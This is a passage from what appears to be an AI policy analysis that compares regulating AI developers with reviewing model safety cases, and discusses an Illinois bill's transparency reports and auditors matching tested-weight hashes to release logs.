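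| Identifiable | Yes, as a legal entity with its affiliates | Yes, as a document; its link to the product depends on hashes and settings |
| Predictive of safety-relevant behaviour | Weak for a particular model; better for how often the company will make mistakes | As good as its evidence and argument, and much weaker after an unrecorded change |
| Subject to controlled change | Partly: a law can require reports about new policies and practices, but the company keeps changing | Good, if changes to the system reopen the claims that depend on them |

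Reviewing the developer or its safety case can't replace testing the model, but it makes those tests more useful. Duties on the developer apply before it has a model to submit and continue between releases. They can also require it to keep records, give evaluators access and report incidents. In the safety case, the developer explains why a particular set of test results is enough for a particular release.

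Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for combining rules for developers with rules for individual models. One option they consider is a law that applies once a developer has trained a single model above $10^{26}$ FLOP, and then covers all the company's risky activities. Illinois partly combines the two, because its developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. An auditor could sample those reports and check whether the hash of the tested weights matches the hash in the release log. The bill seems to allow enough access for this, although it doesn't mention hashes.

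An auditor who reviews the developer once a year would discover a mismatch too late to prevent harm from the release. The developer would therefore need to test for the most dangerous capabilities before each relevant release and give the results to a reviewer at the time. The auditor could later check how the developer ran those tests.
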